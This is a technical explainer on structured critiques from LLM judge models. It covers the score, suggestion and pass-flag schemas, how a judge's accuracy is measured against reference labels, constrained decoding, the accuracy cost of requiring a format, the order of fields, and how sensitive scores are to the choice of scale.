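# Structured critiques from judge models: scores, suggestions and pass flags, and how reliable self-grading is

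## What a structured critique is and how its quality is measured

A structured critique is an evaluation that a language model returns as data with named, typed fields, so software can act on it without a person reading it first. The evaluating model is called the judge model. The work it evaluates usually also comes from a language model. Self-grading is when a model evaluates its own work, in the same conversation or a new one. Developers use structured critiques in automated tests and in loops that send weak drafts back for another attempt.

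Suppose a model summarises the report of a clinical trial. The trial enrolled 240 patients, and the summary gives the number as 420. A program sends the report and the summary to a judge model, which returns this:

```json
{"score": 8, "suggestions": ["Shorten the second sentence"], "passed": true}
```

The critique is correctly formatted, but its judgment is wrong in every field. The score is an integer, the suggestions are a list of strings, and the flag is a true/false value, so the program publishes the summary without an error. But the score is too high for a summary with a false central fact, the one suggestion doesn't correct that fact, and the flag marks the summary as a pass. Agno's *LLM as judge*, part of the documentation of a framework for building AI agents, warns developers that validation covers the shape of the data and its limits, and that they have to check the facts against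 the source separately.

### The fields and their uses

The schema is the machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that a critique must have. For the critique above it takes a few lines of Python, written here with the data-validation library Pydantic:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

class Critique(BaseModel):
    score: int = Field(ge=1, le=10)
    suggestions: list[str]
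    passed: bool
```

A program can apply the schema after the model has written a reply, by rejecting any reply that does not fit. It can also apply the schema during generation through constrained decoding, which excludes every token that would break the schema before the model picks the next one. Both methods would accept the critique of the trial summary.

A developer can use the score to rank drafts, such as picking the best of five, and to track whether this week's prompt does better than last week's. The suggestions go into the prompt for the next draft. The pass flag determines whether the program publishes the summary or sends it back. Pydantic's *LLM as a judge* separates pass/fail checks from scores in its example of a shop's return policy. An answer passes or fails on whether it states the 30-day return window, and its coverage of the policy gets a score from 0 to 1 that developers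 can track over time. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide from the makers of a testing tool, makes the same distinction, with binary verdicts for release gates and graded scores for trend charts and borderline cases.

The harm from a mistake also depends on which field it is in. A judge that scores everything one point too high still ranks the drafts correctly. A suggestion to fix a fault that isn't there wastes a revision and may damage a good draft. A wrong `true` in the pass flag sends a bad summary to readers unless the program has a later check that catches it.

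### Where the pattern came from

Before judge models, developers could grade free text by paying people to read it, which is slow, or by using older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words it shares with a reference answer. Word counts work poorly when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Promptfoo's guide gives the example of a question about resetting a password, which it says has thousands of correct phrasings.

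The name "LLM-as-a-judge" spread in 2023 with a paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Spring's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide for the Java framework Spring AI, still cites these figures as the reason to trust a judge model. But they describe a choice between two answers, where random guessing would agree with the human half the time. They do not transfer to a pass flag, which is a verdict on a single output.

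In *Self-Refine*, also from 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues had one model write a draft, criticise it, and use the criticism to rewrite it, with no further training and no second model. A precursor of the integer score appeared the same year in G-Eval, a method by Liu and colleagues. Pydantic ships a simplified version of G-Eval, in which the judge writes brief reasoning and then a whole-number score, from 1 to 5 by default.

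Anthropic named this loop "evaluator-optimizer", a term many frameworks now use. In Anthropic's code example *Evaluator optimizer* (December 2024), one model call generates a response and another evaluates it, and the loop repeats until the response passes. The *Evaluator optimizer* documentation for fast-agent, a later framework, credits the idea to Anthropic's essay *Building Effective Agents*. According to Anthropic, two signs that the pattern suits a task are that responses demonstrably improve when someone gives feedback and that the model can give meaningful feedback itself.

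The second condition matters most, and the loop cannot test it. *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI* (Tzolov, 2025) gives the usual reason to expect it to hold, that evaluating is easier than generating. A judge only has to check particular properties of an existing text, while a writer has to satisfy every constraint at once. That is plausible for tone or missing sections, but less convincing for the trial summary. To find the false patient number, a judge has to find the enrolment figure in the report and compare the two. This is much the same work as getting the number right in the first place, so a model that misread the report when writing the summary may well misread it again when judging it.

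### Schemas in current use

Published schemas differ mainly in who decides whether an output passes. The judge decides in four of them: Anthropic's example; the "LLM as a judge" pattern that OpenAI's *Examples* lists for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents; the grading class in Pydantic's evaluation library; and the general-purpose grader in Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*. OpAgentsOlympus' *Llm As Judge Pattern*, a third-party adaptation, shows the OpenAI pattern's fields.

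In other systems, the judge supplies numbers and ordinary code turns them into a decision. Spring's guide takes this approach, as does OpenHands' experimental critic, which predicts whether a coding agent has completed its task. In *Scoring*, from gepa_adk, a library for agents built on Google's Agent Development Kit, the judge gives a score and the surrounding program makes any decision.

| Schema | Verdict field | Score | Text or issues | What decides a pass |
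|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL | none | feedback | the judge |
| OpAgentsOlympus | pass, needs_improvement or fail, in a field named `score` | none | feedback | the judge |
| Pydantic | true/false | decimal number | reason | the judge |
| Promptfoo | true/false | 0 to 1 | reason | the judge, plus a score threshold if the user sets one |
| Spring | none | integer, 1 to 4 | evaluation and feedback | code: rating at or above a set value |
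| OpenHands | none | probability of success | a probability for each issue | code: two thresholds |
| gepa_adk | none | 0 to 1 | feedback, guidance, scores per dimension | nothing in the schema |

A critique's text fields depend on the tool's purpose. Pydantic and Promptfoo are for developers testing a system, so their judges give a reason for the verdict, and neither schema has a field for suggestions. Anthropic's and Spring's examples use the critique to revise the output, so it needs to include advice on what to change. gepa_adk requires only the score, so a critique without advice is valid.

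When the judge writes the verdict, the result depends heavily on the instructions. Anthropic's prompt allows a PASS only when the code meets every criterion and the judge has no further suggestions. In the worked example, the task is to write a stack, a simple data structure, whose operations all run in constant time. The first draft does this, and the judge acknowledges that the core algorithm is correct and efficient, but it still returns NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT because the code lacks documentation, type hints and error handling, which were not part of the task. A count of first-draft passes would therefore record this draft as a failure even though it completed the task.

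In OpAgentsOlympus' version of the Agents SDK pattern, the instructions forbid the judge to pass a story outline on the first try, however good it is. A contributor to OpenAI's own copy of the example, zaidrj (2025), reported that the judge kept finding missing elements and the loop could run forever. In July 2025, OpenAI's maintainers merged a fix that tells the judge to give a final result on the fifth attempt, whatever deficiencies remain. Both instructions tie the pass flag to the number of attempts, so a pass on the fifth attempt may reflect the attempt limit rather than the quality of the outline.

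When a judge writes both a flag and a score, the two can also contradict each other. According to Promptfoo's documentation, its software checks only the flag by default, so a critique with `pass: true` and a score of 0 counts as a pass. If the user sets a threshold, the output passes only if the flag is true and the score meets the threshold.

When code computes the verdict, it cannot disagree with the score in this way, and readers can see how strict the check is. OpenHands sends work back when the predicted chance of success is under 60%, or when any single issue is more than 75% likely. A task at 70% overall still goes back if the critic puts "insufficient testing" at 82%. Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators* does the same with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge scores separately. The user weights each criterion and sets the overall passing score.

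None of this makes the underlying number right, as Spring's own demonstration shows. The guide's code asks for the weather in Paris and gives the generating model a fake weather tool that picks one of three temperatures at random (−125, 15 or −255 degrees). The judge is a separate model, to guard against self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own outputs. An answer passes only if the judge rates it 4 out of 4. In the sample run, the judge rejects −255 as physically impossible, then accepts 15 and praises the realistic weather data, although 15 was also picked at random. The judge couldn't check the real temperature, so it checked whether the answer was plausible, and a made-up number can be plausible. A judge that saw the trial summary without the report would have the same problem, since 420 patients is an ordinary size for a trial.

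### Measuring a judge on 100 outputs

To find out how often a judge is right, a developer needs verdicts to compare it with. These are reference labels, the verdicts that count as correct for the purpose of the test, and they can come from a human, a program or a panel of models. Say that a human reader checks 100 trial summaries against their reports and passes or fails each one, and that the judge model grades the same 100:

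| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. The first figure most people compute from it is plain agreement, the share of summaries on which the two give the same verdict. Here that is 75 + 5 = 80 of the 100 summaries, or 80%, close to the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found between humans. But one line of code that returned `passed: true` for every summary, without reading any, would also score 80%, because it would agree with the human on all 80 good ones.

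Splitting the table by the human's verdict separates the judge's two jobs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes:

TPR = 75 / (75 + 5) = 75 / 80 ≈ 0.94

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails:

TNR = 5 / (15 + 5) = 5 / 20 = 0.25

This judge passes most good summaries, but it also passes most bad ones. A bad output that passes is a false pass, and the false pass rate is 1 − TNR, here 0.75. Fifteen of the 20 bad summaries therefore go out, and the one with 420 patients could easily be among them. Bad summaries made up 20% of the original set and make up about 17% of those that passed (15 of 90), so the gate reduced their share only slightly. Half of the ten summaries that the judge sent back for revision were already good.

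"Positive" here means a good output. Some teams build the judge to detect faults and call a detected fault the positive case, which swaps the two rates, so readers should check the convention before comparing published numbers. They should also check how many bad outputs were used to calculate a TNR, because with twenty, one different verdict changes it by 0.05.

Cohen's kappa puts the judge's performance into one number by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give. The judge passes 90% of summaries and the human passes 80%. If the two decided independently, they would both pass 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 of the summaries and both fail 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, for a chance agreement of 0.74. Kappa is the actual agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

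κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The line of code that passes everything gets 0, because chance alone would produce its 80% agreement with the human. The 85% from Zheng and colleagues corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.7, because chance agreement is about 50% for a choice between two answers. So two agreement figures only five points apart can describe a fairly good judge and a nearly useless one.

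Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, which is a drawback when one is more harmful. If the two disagreement cells are swapped, so that only the judge passes 5 summaries and only the human passes 15, kappa is still 0.23, but false passes fall from 15 to 5 and TNR doubles to 0.50. The second judge is clearly better for a gate that protects readers from wrong patient numbers, but the difference is visible only in the separate rates.

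These figures all describe the flag, whereas the usual measure for the score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Pydantic's library computes it by trying every distinct score as the passing mark, plotting TPR against the false pass rate at each, and taking the area under the curve. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where a developer sets the passing mark. For example, a judge that gave every good summary a 9 and every bad one an 8 would have an AUROC of 1, but a program that passed everything from 7 upwards would still publish all the bad ones.

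## Enforcing the schema and ordering its fields

To measure a judge on 100 summaries, a developer needs all 100 critiques in a form that software can read. The developer can request the format in the prompt, check each reply and retry if the format is wrong, or restrict the model to valid output as it generates text.

### Asking, retrying and constraining

The simplest method is to describe the fields in the prompt and parse the reply, but how well this works depends on the model. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, asked 37 mostly older models to judge 15 chatbot answers and return a small JSON object with an explanation and a verdict. Most models included the object in the reply, but only a few returned it alone. Seven models, nearly all of them very small, fell short of the 90% rate of valid JSON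 that the researchers had set as a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro left off closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, so the researchers wrote a more lenient parser to keep it in the study.

Newer models do much better. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 to grade the answers of ten models. Their prompt asked for a JSON object with the extracted answer, a verdict and a one-sentence justification. The judge returned valid JSON in 100.00% of the 414,520 multiple-choice calls and 99.99% of the 72,100 open-ended ones. Every parsed verdict was one of the two allowed words.

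For less reliable models, a program can validate each reply with the `Critique` class shown earlier. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the program sends the error message back and asks for another attempt. If each attempt conforms 90% of the time, independently of the others, one critique in 1,000 will fail three times in a row. But attempts are not always independent. At temperature 0, the model always picks its most probable token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same faulty reply. This is why the second prompt needs to include the error message.

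A retry can also change the verdict, because the judge grades the work again. A judge might first write `"score": "3/10"` with a `false` flag, which fails because the score is text, and then return a 6 with `true`. The program would then discard the first verdict because of a formatting error. Logging the rejected replies shows how often this happens.

Constrained decoding prevents the error in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoder, the software that picks the next token, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

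p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the schema allows token t, and 0 otherwise

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The table shows three steps from the critique of the trial summary, with made-up probabilities.

| Text so far ends in | Model's own probabilities | Schema allows | Z | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"score": ` | `8` 0.45, `7` 0.15, `3` 0.10, a quotation mark 0.30 | a digit from 1 to 9 | 0.70 | `8` 0.64, `7` 0.21, `3` 0.14 |
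| `"score": 8` | a comma 0.85, a decimal point 0.15 | a comma | 0.85 | a comma 1.00 |
| `"passed": ` | `true` 0.80, `false` 0.12, a quotation mark 0.08 | `true` or `false` | 0.92 | `true` 0.87, `false` 0.13 |

At the first step, the mask blocks the quotation mark that would have opened a text value such as "8/10", but 8 remains 4.5 times as likely as 3. At the flag, the mask raises the probability of `false`, the correct verdict for this summary, from 0.12 to 0.13, and that of `true`, the wrong verdict, from 0.80 to 0.87.

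Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Constrained Decoding*. If the correct answer fits the schema, and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, constrained decoding divides the probability of the correct answer by the product of the Z values along the way to it. No Z is larger than 1, so the probability cannot fall, and it rises whenever the model would have given some probability to a forbidden token. However, wrong answers that fit the schema also become more likely.

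The mask also works one token at a time, without looking ahead. Suppose the schema allows scores from 1 to 5, but the judge grades out of 10 and tries to output a 10. If the model writes 10 as two tokens, the decoder allows the `1` and then blocks the `0`, so the program receives the lowest possible score. The prompt therefore has to state the scale even when the decoder enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left out constrained decoding without format instructions because it produced incoherent output.

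Constraining the decoder also slows output somewhat. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested two open models on a current serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once, and found that they kept about 79% to 95% of their normal output speed under a JSON constraint.

### What a valid critique can still get wrong

If the decoder enforces the whole schema, constrained decoding ensures that a finished critique has every required field, each with the right type and an allowed value. Some modes enforce much less, such as the JSON mode in OpenAI's API that Fan (2026) tested in *Capacity, Not Format*, which requires valid JSON but takes no schema. Such a mode would accept `{"verdict": "fine"}` as a critique.

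Numeric limits need a separate check. Nguyen and colleagues enforced integer ranges during generation, such as 0 to 999 for competition answers, by giving a Pydantic class to an open-source decoder called Litelines. A hosted service may not enforce ranges the same way. A developer can test this by instructing the judge to return a score above the allowed maximum, such as 15. If the 15 comes through, the service is not enforcing the range, and the program has to reject the value afterwards. The Pydantic check takes almost no time, so it is worth running on every critique either way.

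Even with constrained decoding, a reply is invalid JSON if the model reaches its token limit before the closing brace. In tests by Lee and colleagues on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), constrained decoding raised the share of valid JSON from 65.0% to 96.2%.

Even in a complete critique, the suggestions or the score can contradict the pass flag. For example, the schema allows the suggestion "Correct the patient number" alongside `"passed": true`. Code can reject a critique whose flag disagrees with its score, but that check would accept the critique of the trial summary because its score and flag agree.

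Verma compared how often models write valid tool calls with how often those calls are correct. In a tool call, a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments as JSON. For the open model Qwen3-8B, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, so the schema changed nothing, and about 45% of their calls were still wrong.

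The cybersecurity audit shows the same gap in a judge, though a much smaller one. Berriche and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. They then had two people label 120 cases chosen to be difficult, such as replies in which the judge had found no final answer. The judge got seven of these wrong. Two of the errors came from the format, because the instructions for a true-or-false task described the expected answer as a letter. The judge's task was easier than most judging, since the prompt included the correct answer and the judge only had to find the model's answer and compare the two.

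Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, write that structured-output constraints reduce their judges' bias toward longer answers and their bias based on the order in which answers appear. They cite work from 2023 for this claim. They cannot test it with their own comparison of five judges, because all five worked under the constraints.

The masking formula gives no reason to expect the constraint to reduce length or order bias. If a judge gives a padded answer a 9 and a concise one a 6, both scores are valid integers, so the decoder allows both. Order bias mostly affects judges that compare two answers side by side, whereas GIM's judges grade one answer at a time. GIM's rubrics, which split most problems into small checks, are a more plausible protection against rewarding length. The judges still differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points.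 To test the claim, a researcher would have to run the same judge with and without the constraint, using answers that differ only in length or order.

### What the format costs in accuracy

Asking for JSON can also change the answer. Lee and colleagues define the format tax as the accuracy of free-text answers minus the accuracy of answers in a required format. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They ran the same format prompts with and without constrained decoding to find where the loss of accuracy came from.

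Asking the six open-weight models for a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the decoder lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the decoder off. Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and often gained some.

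In one case, constrained decoding lowered a model's mathematics accuracy by 59 points. When GPT-5.4 nano was forced to write XML, it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. It didn't have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues think this is probably because its training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

Verma puts most of the cost on the decoder instead. That conclusion comes from three open models and 200 school-level mathematics problems, with five runs each:

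| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Lost to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Most of this disagreement comes from one model. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder lowers accuracy by 1.2 and 4.4 points, not far from the average Lee and colleagues found. Problem difficulty also matters. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. Asking for JSON raised its accuracy by 4.2 points on Verma's school problems and lowered it by about 9 points on the competition problems Lee and colleagues used.

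Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues. In their experiments on open models, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that revealed something about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters. The schema for a pass flag gives no such hint, because it always allows both `true` and `false`.

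Their proof covers a final answer that follows a fixed piece of reasoning, so it does not rule out Verma's result for Llama. If the model has to reason inside the JSON, the constraint can exclude some ways of reaching the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues say that it can then either help or hurt. Verma measured the size of Llama's loss but not its cause.

Fan argues that how much accuracy a model loses by answering in JSON depends on how much spare capacity it has for the task. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's JSON prompt was long, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. To test whether the prompt's length caused the drop, Fan also wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same content. Haiku scored 80.7% with it, so most of the loss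 came from the format.

Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. That may help explain why Lee and colleagues, whose JSON had only two fields (reasoning and answer), found no loss for the same model. But running out of tokens does not explain every loss, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even with four times the token limit and no cut-off replies. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

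Spare capacity is hard to measure in advance. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same accuracy in free text, but only Haiku lost accuracy in JSON. A developer therefore has to test the model with the schema it will use. To test a judge, the developer has it grade the same labelled outputs in free text and in JSON, then compares the true positive and true negative rates.

### Reasoning before the JSON

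Most of the loss disappears when the model works out its answer before writing the JSON. Each token depends on the text before it, so an answer that follows a full calculation can draw on every step. A request for JSON tends to shorten that calculation. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

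Two remedies were tested on the open-weight models. In the first, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made two worse. The second was to switch on thinking, so that the model wrote hidden reasoning before its visible reply. Thinking improved 43 combinations and made 11 worse, so it was riskier, but it needed only one call.

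Fan had models reason freely and then write the JSON in the same reply. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. By Fan's calculation, this recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version with constrained decoding, in which the decoder applies the schema only after the model has finished reasoning. It added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

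A forced function call can leave a model no room to reason. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answer as function arguments, the model wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% in free text to 10%. A developer who gets critiques this way should check that the judge can reason before the call, or at least give it a text field to reason in.

All these figures come from mathematics, science and logic, where a model may need many steps to reach an answer. Checking the patient number in the trial summary takes fewer steps. Lee and colleagues say that simple extraction tasks may show smaller effects than they found. On writing tasks, thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. None of these experiments measured how much a format harms a judge's verdicts, so they don't establish how large the losses would be in judging.

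### Critique first or verdict first

The order of the fields inside the JSON raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The model writes them from left to right, so an earlier field can influence a later one. In the schema shown earlier, the score comes first. The judge commits to an 8 before it has written a single suggestion, and it may then choose suggestions that suit an 8. The usual advice is to put the critique first:

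```python
class Critique(BaseModel):
    suggestions: list[str]
    score: int = Field(ge=1, le=10)
    passed: bool
```

The judge now has to look for faults before it picks a score. If it writes that the report has 240 patients and the summary 420, it can use both figures when it sets the pass flag. But if it misreads the report and writes that the numbers match, that mistake can lead it to set the wrong flag.

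Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the orders directly in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their judges decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met one rubric criterion. The judge wrote an explanation followed by a true/false verdict, a verdict followed by an explanation, or only a verdict.

The researchers then used the verdicts to train two small models. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and each answer received a reward equal to the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Training made the better-rated answers more likely. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on four test sets. Two judges, two trained models and four test sets made 16 settings.

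Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the best result in 12 of the 16 settings, and each of the other two versions was best in three, counting ties. The advantage depended heavily on the judge. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, putting the verdict first won or tied in all eight settings. With the larger GPT-OSS-20B, it had no clear advantage, winning or tying in four of eight.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate explanations, which then push it toward the wrong verdict. One of the largest gains from putting the verdict first fits this idea. On a science test with the small judge, the trained model scored 0.302 when the explanation came first, 0.346 when the verdict came first, and 0.340 with no explanation. Most of the gain therefore came from not having an explanation before the verdict.

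The researchers also checked the accuracy of the verdicts on a fixed set of answers. Putting the verdict first was the most accurate option in five of eight settings. Compared with putting the explanation first, it raised the true positive rate and lowered the true negative rate, so the judge accepted more good work but also more bad work. This may be acceptable in training, where the verdicts are mainly used to tell which of eight answers are better, but a program that publishes whatever passes would publish more bad work.

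Putting the verdict first also made the explanation more likely to support it in seven of eight settings, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B. This may only show that a model is good at defending a verdict it has already written. An explanation that praises the trial summary supports a `true` flag even if the flag is wrong.

These results are weak evidence about how a strong current judge would perform. Both judges were small, and the advantage was already smaller at 20 billion parameters. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three other models, so "accurate" here means agreeing with those models. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also checked the explanations and graded the trained models, so any bias it has could affect all three results.

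Many current judges also have a thinking step, in which they analyse the work before writing the JSON. Their verdict follows that analysis whichever field comes first, so field order is probably a minor choice for them. Zhang and colleagues switched thinking off in a separate set of experiments, but do not say whether it was on in the ones described here. Putting the verdict first is worth trying with a small judge that has no thinking step, provided that the developer checks how many bad outputs it passes.

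### True/false or 0 to 10, one criterion or all of them

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the true/false verdict on each criterion with a score from 0 to 10. The scores produced better models after training in 10 of the 16 settings, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. The main reason seems to be that scores separated more of the eight answers. True/false verdicts often gave several of them the same reward, and ties provide no training signal.

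But the prompts in this comparison also differed in field order. The true/false prompt asked for the explanation first, while the 0-to-10 prompt asked for the score first. A fairer comparison uses the true/false runs that also put the verdict first. In the published results, the 0-to-10 scores beat those runs in only seven of 16 settings, all with GPT-OSS-20B. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, true/false does better every time. The advantage of 0-to-10 scores with the larger judge therefore doesn't depend on the field order.

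The finer scale did not make the judgments more accurate overall, and GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate in all four of its settings. True/false verdicts also agreed with their explanations better than scores did in seven of eight settings. Scores looked more stable when the judge repeated a call, but the measure favours them because it counts a change from 7 to 8 as 90% agreement and a change from `true` to `false` as none.

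The last comparison tested one call per criterion against a single call for the whole rubric. The single call is cheaper, but it was less accurate in seven of eight settings, and training with it produced better models in only six of 16. With the single call, the small judge marked more criteria as met at every position in the list, especially early and in the middle, and its explanations matched its verdicts much less often. GPT-OSS-20B changed far less between the two methods.

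Separate calls are an affordable way to avoid this when a rubric has a few criteria, but the cost grows quickly on a large benchmark. Patel and colleagues judge each criterion separately, so grading one model once on GIM takes more than 4,000 judge calls. They plan to test how many criteria they can put in a single call before individual scores change.

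## Choosing the scale and reading the score

The `Critique` class requires a whole-number score from 1 to 10 but doesn't define what a 7 means. A developer has to decide what range to use, whether to describe its levels, and how much to rely on a single score.

### What an integer score is

The integer in the score field is a token that the decoder picks from a probability distribution. In the masking example, an 8 ended up with a probability of 0.64 and a 3 with 0.14. At temperature 0, the judge returns the 8. At temperature 1, the decoder samples in proportion to these probabilities, so about one call in seven would return a 3 for the same summary.

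The same score can also mean different things from different judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, on the exam's scale of 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points higher than the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points lower. Yet their marks correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.50 and 0.53. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average mark on the same essays by 133 points, which would look like a large drop in quality on a chart of weekly scores.

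### The same answers on thirteen scales

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested how much the range alone matters. They took 2,284 answers that GPT-5-mini had written for six benchmarks and had the same model score each answer on thirteen scales. Only the minimum and maximum in the prompt changed. To compare the results, the researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100:

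normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A 4 on a 0–5 scale and an 8 on a 0–10 scale both become 80. The 0–5 scale served as the reference. The table pools the published counts for the other twelve, and its last column shows how the average score changed on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests.

| Scale | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points | Change in Arena-Hard average |
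|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% | −4.1 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 4.4% | −2.6 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 5.1% | −3.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% | −4.1 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 4.9% | +0.2 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% | 6.2% | +0.6 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% | 6.5% | −2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% | −2.5 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 6.3% | −3.1 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% | 6.9% | −2.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% | −9.1 |
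| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% | −7.5 |

Across all twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Few developers would choose some of these ranges, but on the familiar 0–10 and 0–100 scales about one score in ten still moved by more than 10 points. Rounding alone can't explain these moves, because even on the 0–5 scale it shifts a score by at most half a step, or 10 points.

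Kim and colleagues also added two benchmarks, one of real user queries and one of writing tasks, and compared types of task. On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgment, against 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer. The researchers counted the most sensitive benchmark, IFEval at 26.0%, as a judgment task, although it tests explicit instructions that a program can check. Moving it to the other group narrows the gap to 17.9% against 14.6%.

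The worst results came from ranges whose maximum is an unusual number. In a follow-up test, 81.5% of scores given on a range of 6.2 to 7.2 differed by more than 10 points from the 0–100 reference scores after conversion. GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80 on that range. On a range of 6 to 7, where 7.0 is the top mark, 16.0% of scores differed by that much. Telling the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum reduced the share of scores that didn't match the 0–5 scores from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

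Scores clustered even on the ordinary 0–5 scale, where GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of the answers a 5. Many of those answers may have deserved it, but the scores are then little help in telling which answer is better. Two answers picked at random would both get a 5 about 62% of the time (0.789 × 0.789).

Sensitivity to the scale also depended on the judge. On science and mathematics questions, switching from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Rankings were more stable than individual scores. When GPT-5-mini scored eight models on two benchmarks with six of the scales, their order never changed, although their Arena-Hard averages fell by almost 10 points on the worst scales. A developer can therefore compare average scores on one fixed scale, but an 85 on one scale is not equivalent to an 85 on another.

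### Scale effect or noise

Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but report no second run on the 0–5 scale. Some of the scores that changed might also have changed if the judge had scored the same answers again on the same scale, so the 14.2% may include run-to-run noise as well as the effect of the scale.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) includes the missing control. It reran Arena-Hard's own judge, which compares two answers, without changing anything. The overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. Asking the judge for only a label raised that share by another 28.2 percentage points. Without the rerun, the whole change would have looked like an effect of asking for only a label.

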